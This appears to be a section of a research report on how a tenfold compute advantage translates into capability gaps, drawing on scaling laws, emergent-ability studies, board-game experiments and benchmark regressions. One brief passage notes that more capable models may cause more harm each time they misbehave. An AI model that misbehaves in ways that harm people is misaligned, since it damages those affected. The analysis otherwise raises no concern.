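Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's success curves cannot establish whether an agent's risk of failure per minute rises or falls during a task. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, agents fail most of the hard ones early, so the average risk appears to decline even if it is constant or rising within every task. Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate this effect from a real change in risk. For five leading models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed against a constant or declining risk. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people. The analysis also depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data,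 so the question remains unsettled.

Agents sometimes do worse than the independent-steps rule predicts and sometimes better. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B completed 22% of long tasks, when the rule predicted 33%. But the ten models in the study averaged 50.5% on long tasks, while the rule predicts about 34% for a model with their average score on short tasks.

If the risk per step changes during a task, the gap between the two horizons, measured in steps, changes in size but still widens with scale. Suppose the accumulated risk over n steps is ε × n^k, where k = 1 is the constant-risk case. The leader's horizon is then 1.43^(1/k) times the follower's at every scale. This multiple is 1.8 for k = 0.6, which is at the low end of one set of estimates Zhao cites for leading models, and 1.2 for k = 2, where risk rises during a task.

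*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task as an opponent whose strength is its length, without dividing it into steps. In the simplest version, a model with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), so its 80% horizon is h/4. If h grows as a power of compute, a fixed compute ratio again means a fixed ratio of horizons.

The conclusion would change if no amount of compute could remove some errors, such as those that vague instructions or unreliable tools might cause. If such errors ruined 0.1% of steps, no model's 50% horizon could exceed about 690 steps. The gap in the example would peak at about 62 steps and then close, because the horizon would be a bounded metric. So the horizon gap can keep widening only if error rates can keep falling towards zero.

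### The gap in months

Unlike the other gaps, the lag is the same on every metric. To derive it, let the leader's effective compute in year t be C₀ × g^t, where g is the yearly growth factor. The follower's is C₀ × g^t / R. The leader had that amount T years earlier if

C₀ × g^(t − T) = C₀ × g^t / R.

This simplifies to g^T = R, so the lag is

T = ln R / ln g.

In the worked example, the follower is equally many months behind on the 20-step task, the 200-step task and the horizon.

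At a compute ratio of R = 10, the follower lags by about ten months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and by ten and a half months at the 14-fold growth used earlier. If this growth rate, g, falls to fivefold a year, the lag rises to 17 months. That would happen if physical training compute grew 1.8-fold a year instead of fivefold while algorithms kept improving 2.8-fold a year. A follower can therefore fall further behind in months even though the compute ratio and the ratio of horizons stay the same.

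Slower compute growth could have a larger effect, because developers need compute for the experiments that improve algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so the lag at a given R doubles. When they applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028, the first system with a 50% horizon of one month arrived in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, so it excludes the possibility that AI researchers speed up algorithmic progress on their own.

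When growth changes, the lag also depends on the direction in which it is measured. scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from a forward-looking lag, the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal when growth is steady. If g dropped from 14 to 5 today, the backward-looking lag at R = 10 would still be 10.5 months, but the forward-looking lag would be 17 months.

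The formula assumes that both sides receive new methods at the same time. If the follower gets them six months late, the lag at g = 14 grows from 10.5 to almost 13 months. If distillation cuts the effective ratio from ten to just over three, the lag falls to between five and six months. Even methods that both sides share can help the leader more. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that much algorithmic progress saves proportionally more compute at larger scale, which would make the effective ratio grow while the physical ratio stayed at ten.

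The lag also gives a rough estimate of the ratio between the leader's and the follower's horizons. If horizons double every seven months, a leader that is ten and a half months ahead is 1.5 doublings ahead, so its horizon is 2.8 times the follower's. With the more recent doubling time of about four months that scaling01 gives for software engineering, the ratio is about six, if g is still 14. Both ratios are well above the 1.43 in the worked example. If growth in effective compute explains the whole trend, errors on real tasks fall considerably faster than they would with an exponent taken from loss.

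### When only rank counts

Some rewards depend only on ranking. A government contract, for instance, may go to whichever model scores highest, however small the margin. Fogelson and colleagues note that their classification does not cover such rewards, because the outcome depends on several competitors at once. If a test ranked models without error, the developer with more compute would win every time, even on a metric where the gap had almost vanished.

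Because test results involve chance, the value of a small lead depends on how precisely the test measures it. Suppose a buyer gives the two models in the worked example 100 tasks of 20 steps each, chooses the one that completes more, and tosses a coin if they tie. The leader wins about 88% of the time at first. After compute grows 100-fold for both models, it wins 80% of the time, and after another 100-fold growth, 72%. With 1,000 tasks instead of 100, the leader would still win more than 99% of the time after the first 100-fold growth.

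In a direct contest, the opponent improves too. The leader in the board-game example wins 76% of its games against the follower at every scale, although both beat the fixed opponent almost every time. In a game that perfect players would draw, even this advantage would eventually disappear. When the reward goes to whoever reaches a certain level first, as in finding a particular software flaw, the lag matters more than the gap in points.

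### Choosing a metric by what users value

Fogelson and colleagues recommend choosing the metric according to what people gain from the capability. They describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. Her benefit peaks at a 100% success rate, so the leader's model eventually offers her almost nothing extra. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible task with tolerable reliability, so a better model is always worth more to him.

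Sinha and colleagues suggest that task length may reflect economic value better than accuracy on short tests, since employers often pay people for their time. This argument is most convincing for work that is hard to divide. If a manager can cut a 200-step job into ten pieces and check each one with little effort, the relevant measure is success on 20-step tasks, where the gap shrinks. The required reliability also matters. Ord calculates that, if the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Requiring 99% reliability would therefore reduce the leader's initial advantage from 21 steps to less than one.

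Two companies can even value the same error rate differently. One that always runs 10,000 steps a day has 43 fewer failures a day with the leader's model than with the follower's at first, and 21 fewer after the 100-fold growth. Another that can tolerate a fixed number of failures, and expands its use until it reaches that number, cares about the steps completed per failure. The leader's advantage on that metric grows from 30 steps to 61.

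The same can happen with harm. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the share of test cases in which a model misbehaves cannot exceed 100%, but more capable models may do more damage each time they misbehave. Expected harm can therefore grow even as misbehaviour becomes rarer.

Users may also raise their demands as models improve. Suppose they always move on to tasks that the leader's model completes half the time. In the worked example, the follower's model then completes 37% of them at every scale. The gap stays at 13 points, although it would close on any fixed task.

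## Training experiments on smooth gains and sudden jumps

The worked examples in the previous section assumed a relationship between compute and capability. Some researchers have measured that relationship by testing models of many different sizes on the same tasks. Their results are evidence about whether abilities grow gradually as loss falls, or stay absent and then appear suddenly. If they appear suddenly, a leader with ten times the follower's compute can have an ability that the follower lacks altogether until the follower's compute has grown tenfold.

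### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of cases from published work. In the cases below, models saw at most a few solved examples before each question and scored close to chance until training compute reached the amount shown.

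| Task | Model family | Training compute (operations) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | LaMDA | 10^23 | 68 billion |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

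The last case comes close to a direct comparison at R = 10. GPT-3 failed Word in Context even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM models had no significant design change, yet they improved sharply on the task between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, a roughly ninefold increase in compute.

Wei and colleagues stressed that better data or training can lower the compute an ability needs. LaMDA needed over four times as much compute as GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic. If a follower's models were as efficient as GPT-3 and the leader's only as efficient as LaMDA, a tenfold compute ratio would have the same effect on that task as a ratio of 2.3. But some techniques favour the leader because they help only models trained with enough compute. Asking LaMDA to write out its reasoning before answering helped only from about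 10^23 training operations. Training models to follow instructions improved those trained with 10^23 operations but made those trained with 7 × 10^21 or fewer worse.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that researchers had created the jumps by their choice of metric. On an addition problem with a five-digit answer, exact-match scoring gives credit only if all five digits are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right 60% of the time scores about 8%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores about 59%. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a hundred questions.

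Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps depend on the scoring metric, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models grew. When the same outputs were scored by edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to reach the right answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where none had been reported, by using a strict enough metric.

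This is strong evidence about arithmetic but weaker evidence about jumps in general. Errors on different tokens are not in fact independent, as acknowledged in a footnote. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss improved while their scores were still at chance, but they could not tell from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise. They added that exact-match scoring cannot explain the jumps on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

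Even when the metric fully explains a jump, a user may still experience one. Someone who needs correct invoices, for example, gains little from a model that gets most digits right, because a single wrong digit makes an invoice wrong. For such a user, the capability gap widens before it closes, as it did on the 200-step task in the previous section.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by loss instead of size. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens, and 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion. All used the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size.

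On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose gradually rather than jumping. These four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

To check whether the scoring had produced the kink, Du and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the correct option in MMLU and C-Eval. This continuous metric showed the same kink. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options. The Brier score improved before loss reached 2.2, but only towards 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of four options a 25% chance. This means the models were only becoming less confident in wrong answers. That could explain part of the disagreement,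 because Schaeffer and colleagues relied on the Brier score to show that LaMDA's abilities improve smoothly.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports sharp transitions on a continuous metric, the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

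At a fixed compute ratio, a threshold in loss matters even though the loss gap is small. With the constants used earlier, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 0.087 nats behind when the leader has 10^24 operations. If the threshold falls between their two losses, the leader has started to improve on the task while the follower still scores at chance. Fogelson and colleagues allow for this case in their classification of metrics, where a steep rise changes the timing but not the long-run result.

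The figure of 2.2 applies only to this set of models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues also caution that larger models may show no further thresholds.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed an explanation for how loss can fall smoothly even if abilities appear suddenly. Under this proposal, a model's knowledge consists of a very large number of discrete skills, each of which it has either learned or not. Some skills help predict far more text than others. If usefulness falls off as a power law from the most useful skill to the least, and models learn the most useful skills first, the many small jumps add up to a smooth power law for loss.

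The researchers built a task with 500 subtasks to demonstrate this. Each subtask requires a network to work out whether the sum of three particular bits, out of a hundred, is odd or even. The most common subtask came up far more often than the rarest. As the researchers increased the size of the network or the amount of training data, it learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while its average loss fell as a power law.

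The model makes it possible to count how many skills separate a leader from a follower. The number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, N, and reducible loss falls as N^(−α). A network also needs enough examples of each skill, so the number it can learn from D tokens grows as D^(1/(1+α)). Michaud and colleagues stop there. If a developer balances the two limits, and compute is proportional to N × D, then

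number of skills ∝ C^(1/(2+α)).

The number of skills grows as C^0.43 when α = 0.34, the exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for model size. (This α implies an exponent of 0.25 for data, not far from their fitted 0.28.) At R = 10, the leader has 2.7 times as many skills as the follower at every scale. The table starts from an arbitrary 1,000 skills.

| | Follower's skills | Leader's skills | Skills only the leader has | Share of predictions that use them |
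|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 2,680 | 1,680 | 2.3% |
| After both scale 100-fold | 7,160 | 19,140 | 11,980 | 1.2% |

So the number of skills that only the leader has grows sevenfold, while their importance for predicting ordinary text falls by half. The gap is closing when measured on average text, but someone who needs a rare skill, such as answering specialised biology questions or explaining how an obscure program works, is increasingly likely to find that only the leader's model has it.

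It is unclear how well real language models fit this picture. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for the Pythia models, an open family all trained on the same text. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills at once. That would fit the theory, but it also makes the theory hard to refute. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of skills from more basic assumptions, but concludes that networks learn them gradually and in parallel instead of one at a time.

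According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), skills emerge in a stable order across model families. A follower should therefore acquire the leader's abilities in much the same order, but later. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the discrete-skill model to developers who have run out of new text. Training on the same text again adds no new examples of rare skills, so a larger model helps less. If the leader and the follower had both exhausted the same text, the leader could use its extra compute to train a larger model, but that model would learn fewer new skills than if it had new text.

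How sudden jumps affect the gap depends on how the thresholds are spaced, which these studies leave open. If the thresholds were evenly spaced in loss, a leader with ten times the follower's compute would be ahead by fewer and fewer abilities as both grew, because the loss gap shrinks. If they were evenly spaced in the logarithm of compute, the number would stay constant. In the discrete-skill model, it grows. No experiment has settled which of these describes the abilities that people care about. Wei and colleagues' list cannot settle it because it includes only tasks that people chose to test on the model sizes that existed.

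### Jumps that depend on chance

A model's weights start at random values, and the order of its training text is usually random too. A number called a seed determines both. Most scaling studies train one model at each size, so they cannot separate the effects of size and seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of random seeds at each size. In one task, networks trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped at a particular size with some seeds and rose almost in a straight line with others. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, depending on whether they had learned a general method of addition. The share that had learned one rose gradually with size, so average accuracy improved smoothly while the most common result jumped. The two groups were still visible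 on a continuous metric based on loss.

No single-layer network could handle the longer numbers, however wide it was, so there was also a real minimum size. But this minimum was well below the size at which most networks succeeded, so a study with one seed per size would have overestimated it.

To avoid the expense of training language models from scratch, Zhao and colleagues randomly reset the last layers of Qwen2.5 models 80 times and retrained them on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned to reply with one of the answer options, and the other scored at or above chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format every time. This suggests that part of the well-known jump in MMLU scores comes from learning the answer format,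 which would make the jump a poor guide to sudden gains in more consequential abilities. Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since scores on GSM8K, which has no answer options, showed a kink at the same loss in Du and colleagues' models.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* confirms the effect of seeds in Pythia models and finds that skills also appear at random times during training.

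Randomness makes a compute advantage less certain to give a lead on any one ability. A follower's model can, by luck, learn a skill that the leader's model lacks. But more compute also allows more attempts. If 30% of training runs at a certain size learn a skill, a developer with enough compute for ten runs has a 97% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 30% for a developer with enough for only one. The developer with more compute could instead train one larger model, which is more likely to learn the skill than a small one. At the frontier, only training a larger model is realistic, because the largest runs are too expensive to repeat many times.

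### How long models can follow a plan

Sinha and colleagues, whose formula shows how small gains per step lengthen the tasks a model can complete, also tested models on long tasks. To measure execution separately from knowledge and planning, they gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The words it received served as the plan, and the list contained all the necessary knowledge.

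Sinha and colleagues compared models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. All but the two smallest, which have 4 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect on the first turn. The best, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, and smaller models failed much sooner. The length of task that models could complete grew with model size and showed no sign of levelling off, which is consistent with the widening gap in the previous section. But the paper did not fit a scaling law, because each family had at most four sizes. Sampling many answers from a small model and taking the most common one did not reproduce the gain from a larger model.

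They also found that models make more mistakes after they have made one. They replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the lower the accuracy. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Steps are therefore not independent, although the formula assumes they are.

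Errors that cause further errors affect the task length they report less than it may seem. They count a task as failed at the first mistake, so a run that is still succeeding has no errors in its history. Such errors matter more in ordinary work, where an agent can make a mistake, notice it and continue. A follower's model would tend to make mistakes earlier in that work and then get worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. It describes a pattern in which agents either do fine or go badly off course, with no reliable way yet to predict which.

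A change in training did remove the problem. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were equally accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reasoning also let models do longer tasks in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could chain no more than six additions when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. A follower can gain more on this task by adopting such a method than by using a larger model, although the method requires more inference compute.

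Among leading models from the same year, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This eighteenfold spread is hard to attribute to compute, because the developers used different methods and the experiment did not control for them.

Real tasks also involve planning, which the experiment deliberately left out. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) examined over 3,100 attempts by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in four domains. As tasks got longer, planning and memory errors became the dominant cause of failure. The paper concludes that larger base models will not be enough without better methods. It infers this from the types of failure and did not test it by training models of different sizes. If this is correct, a fixed compute ratio gives a smaller advantage on real tasks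 than on Sinha and colleagues' running-total task.

### Board games as a direct test

Games allow a cleaner test of a constant ratio, because players with different amounts of compute can compete against each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, a method by which a program learns a game only by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million matches.

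For each board, the best rating achievable with a given amount of training compute followed the same pattern. It was flat while networks played at random, then rose by about 500 Elo points with each tenfold increase in compute, and flattened again at perfect play. On the rising part, rating is linear in the logarithm of compute, so a constant compute ratio gives a constant Elo lead.

Jones summarises the slope by saying that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two-thirds of the time. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with a lead of d points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Doubling compute is worth about 150 points on Jones's slope, which gives a slightly higher figure of 70%. Two-thirds is exact for a simple model that Jones compares with his results, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. In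 that model, a player with R times its opponent's compute wins with probability R / (R + 1).

| Compute ratio | Elo lead | Win rate from the measured slope | Win rate in the random-number model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 151 | 70% | 67% |
| 3 | 239 | 80% | 75% |
| 10 | 500 | 95% | 91% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 99% |

A tenfold compute advantage is nearly decisive in a direct match as long as both players are on the rising part of the curve. While both players move at random, compute makes no difference. Once the leader begins to improve, the gap widens until the follower also reaches the rising part. When the leader plays perfectly, it can improve no further, and the follower catches up as its compute grows by another factor of ten. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the leader keeps its advantage longer in harder games.

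Jones had expected that performance might leap when a network discovered some key insight. He saw no such leap, and wrote that this might be peculiar to Hex, whose rules are very simple. The relationship between compute and performance seems to be more general. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. Ratings can mislead if programs of one type play only each other, but *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found almost the same dependence on network size when it rated AlphaZero players only by their matches with a different kind of program.

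The follower in Hex can also make up for less training by searching more moves during the game. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training compute improved play about as much as 15 times as much compute during the game. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute could therefore match the leader by using about 15 times as much compute on every move. This might be practical for a few important matches but not for a service with millions of users.

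The win rates may not carry over to language models or to competition between countries, for several reasons. Both players in Hex used the same algorithm, so neither could copy the other's outputs or gain from a better method. They generated their own training data without limit, and the rules made the winner clear at once. Language models have mostly learned from a finite supply of human text, although reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is closer to the situation in Hex. A win rate also describes a contest with one opponent, and most uses of AI don't involve one. Jones's largest networks used about 10^17 operations, roughly forty million times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

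### From small models to the frontier

The best-controlled experiments are among the smallest. Zhao and colleagues could train hundreds of networks per size only because the networks were tiny. Du and colleagues' largest run, with 32 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, took about 5 × 10^23 operations and was done with only one seed. It used an eighth of the compute estimated for R1 and around an eightieth of the more speculative estimate for o1. Wei and colleagues covered larger models, but these came from different developers and differed in much more than compute.

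Whether small experiments predict larger ones depends on the task. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a simple law that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, and concludes that accuracy scales predictably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) finds simple formulas less reliable. Across 66 tasks, some scores rose steadily, some levelled off and some fell as models grew, so on a few tasks the developer with more compute would do worse. A neural network trained on the histories of other models predicted accuracy with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve. An error of that size is tolerable when forecasting average performance, but near a threshold it could be larger than the whole difference between a model that guesses and one that has begun to learn.

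The experiments therefore support different curves for different tasks at a fixed compute ratio: a straight line in Hex between random and perfect play, a delayed rise on MMLU and GSM8K, and apparently growing returns on long sequences of simple steps. They cannot show how much a difference in performance matters in practice, because errors such as a wrong running total or a lost game of Hex have no consequences outside the experiments.

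## What a multiple of compute buys across released models

There are hundreds of released models, and unlike the models in most training experiments, they include frontier models. But they differ in more than compute, because developers use different data and methods, and newer models benefit from newer research. Several groups have used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to estimate how much of the difference in capability comes from compute.

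*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) compared benchmark scores with training compute. According to the summary in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), compute predicted scores moderately well, and scores rose along a rough S-curve as the logarithm of compute increased. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences in scores among about 100 public models. Within a family of models, these abilities rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability.

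### How a capability index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can compare models only over a narrow range of capability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed a method for combining many benchmarks into one wider scale. Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

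The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

This is the logistic function, an S-curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is low if the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, because scores then rise slowly over a wide range of capability.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope so that the formula matched the scores as closely as possible. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set WinoGrande, a benchmark of pronoun puzzles, to difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o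 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year in data from 2023 to 2025 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

### Why a constant gap is partly built in

The fit uses neither compute nor release dates, yet the resulting capabilities rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Part of the explanation is the logistic function itself. Solving the formula for capability gives

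C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / a.

The logarithm in this expression is the log-odds of the score. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the log-odds on some benchmark. Successive models, each with ten times the compute of the last, might then score 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. A leader with ten times the follower's compute is ahead by 15 points, then 23, 23 and 15. On the index, all four gaps equal 1/a. So if every benchmark follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, the index must be linear in that logarithm, and a constant compute ratio must produce a constant gap on the index.

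Ho and colleagues chose the logistic function partly because earlier research, including Owen's, had found such curves. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic, so the two fit the data almost equally well.

The scores also don't determine how far apart two capability levels are, because one can stretch the top of the scale and adjust the formula to match without changing the predicted scores. The time horizon is close to such a stretched version of the index. For models with a measured horizon, Ho and colleagues found that it is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes, where C is the model's index value (R² = 0.85). A constant gap on the index therefore corresponds to a constant ratio of horizons but a growing difference in hours, so a steady index gap doesn't show that the leader's practical advantage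 is steady.

The straight line is still partly an empirical finding. If extra compute had begun to help much less at the largest scales, the largest models would have made less progress on the harder benchmarks, and the index would have levelled off.

### The gap that a tenfold difference predicts

To find what compute is worth on the index, Ho and colleagues fitted the equation

C = k × ln(training compute) + b,

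where b stands for the quality of a developer's methods. They estimated k within families that share a training recipe, so that better methods could not pass for the effect of compute. The slope k was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with four models in each family. At the average of 0.168, ten times the compute is worth 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. That is the distance from GPT-4o to o1-mini at its high reasoning setting.

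*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a single benchmark but far more models. It analyzes the MMLU-Pro scores, corrected for guessing, of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its regression explains each model's log-odds of a correct answer by training compute, release period, developer and a remainder specific to the model. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds (standard error 0.19), which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. The regression predicts that a leader with ten times the follower's compute will score 35% if the follower scores 20%, 69% if the follower scores 50%, and about 98% if the follower scores 95%.

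Whitfill and colleagues estimated that the time horizon grows as training compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute makes it 2.8 times as long. They corrected for how developers use their compute by counting only what an efficient developer would have needed to reach the same loss. One aspect of this use is the amount of training text per parameter. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models got less text per parameter. This ratio has probably stayed closer to constant among the models that METR measured.

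These results are in three different units, but dividing each by the frontier's pace on the same metric gives the time the frontier takes to match the gain from ten times the compute.

| Slope estimated from | What ten times the compute buys | Range | Months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: 12 Llama models | 0.39 index units | 0.28–0.46 across families | 8 (6–10) |
| Mertens and colleagues: 809 models | 2.2 times the odds on MMLU-Pro | 1.5–3.2 (95% interval) | 6 (3–9) |
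| Mertens and colleagues: 61 larger models from major developers | 1.6 times the odds on MMLU-Pro | 1.3–2.0 (95% interval) | 3.5 (2–5) |
| Whitfill and colleagues: Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 2.8 times the time horizon | two families only | 10.5 |

The estimates in months for MMLU-Pro are rough because they rest on only two models, Llama 2 70B from July 2023 and GPT-4.5 from February 2025. The last row assumes that horizons double every seven months. With the more recent doubling time of four months, its value would be six months. If leader and follower share the same methods, the last column also gives the lag at R = 10. Most values in that column are somewhat below the ten and a half months calculated earlier from growth in effective compute.

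All three equations treat a tenfold increase in compute as worth the same at every scale, so they can't be used to test whether its value changes. But two other checks by the same researchers suggest that its value falls. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers at the median compute, and found that a tenfold increase added 1.10 to the log-odds in the lower half but only 0.47 in the upper half (third row of the table). Whitfill and colleagues found that a downward-bending curve fitted their data slightly better than a straight line. Taken literally, their curve has a ceiling, so the horizon gap at a constant compute ratio would eventually close if methods were held fixed.

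Neither check is strong. The first has only 61 models in each half, and errors in the estimated compute of large closed models would make the upper slope look flatter than it is. The second relies on two model families. But both point to a shrinking gap.

### Scale and skill

Mertens and colleagues also asked how much of the difference between models comes from compute and how much from a developer's own techniques, its "secret sauce". Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all models and 45% among major developers' models. Across all models, the developer's identity explained another 14%, and nearly half of the variation was unexplained.

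These other influences can matter more than a tenfold difference in compute. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of the same compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after allowing for release date.

A leader with ten times the compute can therefore have the weaker model. If the logarithms of these efficiency differences follow a bell curve, the 41-fold spread implies that when one model is picked at random from each of two equally skilled developers, the model with ten times the compute scores higher about 87% of the time. With three times the compute, it scores higher 70% of the time. These probabilities are the same at every scale. Chance probably matters less at the frontier, where developers can put their best people and methods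 into one flagship model.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to it. Their main evidence is the step from Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, to GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and by their estimate used about 5,000 times as much compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5 in total. In their regression, compute contributed 2.9, shared progress in methods 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, but these gains were offset by 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did much worse than predicted for its size.

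That large correction suggests that the regression overstates compute's contribution. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. If it were a tenth of the estimate, compute would account for 2.1 of the 2.5 and the correction would shrink to 0.5. With the lower slope for larger models, compute would account for 1.7, about two-thirds of the gain, and would still be the largest single factor.

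### What else could produce these slopes

The training compute of 16 models, mostly large closed ones, was undisclosed, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates published on the website LifeArchitect.ai. When they repeated the analysis without these models, they still found that compute was the main driver of frontier progress, but this check removes many of the models that defined the frontier. The compute figures also cover only the training of the model itself, and exclude the compute used for failed experiments and for any stronger model that supplied training data.

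Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a comparison that ignores release date overstates the effect of compute. When Ho and colleagues ignored model families and fitted one line through all models, k rose to 0.22, which implies a gap of 0.51 units for a tenfold difference in compute. When they included release date in the regression, their results imply a k of about 0.12, or a gap of 0.28 units. Including release date therefore nearly halves the predicted gap.

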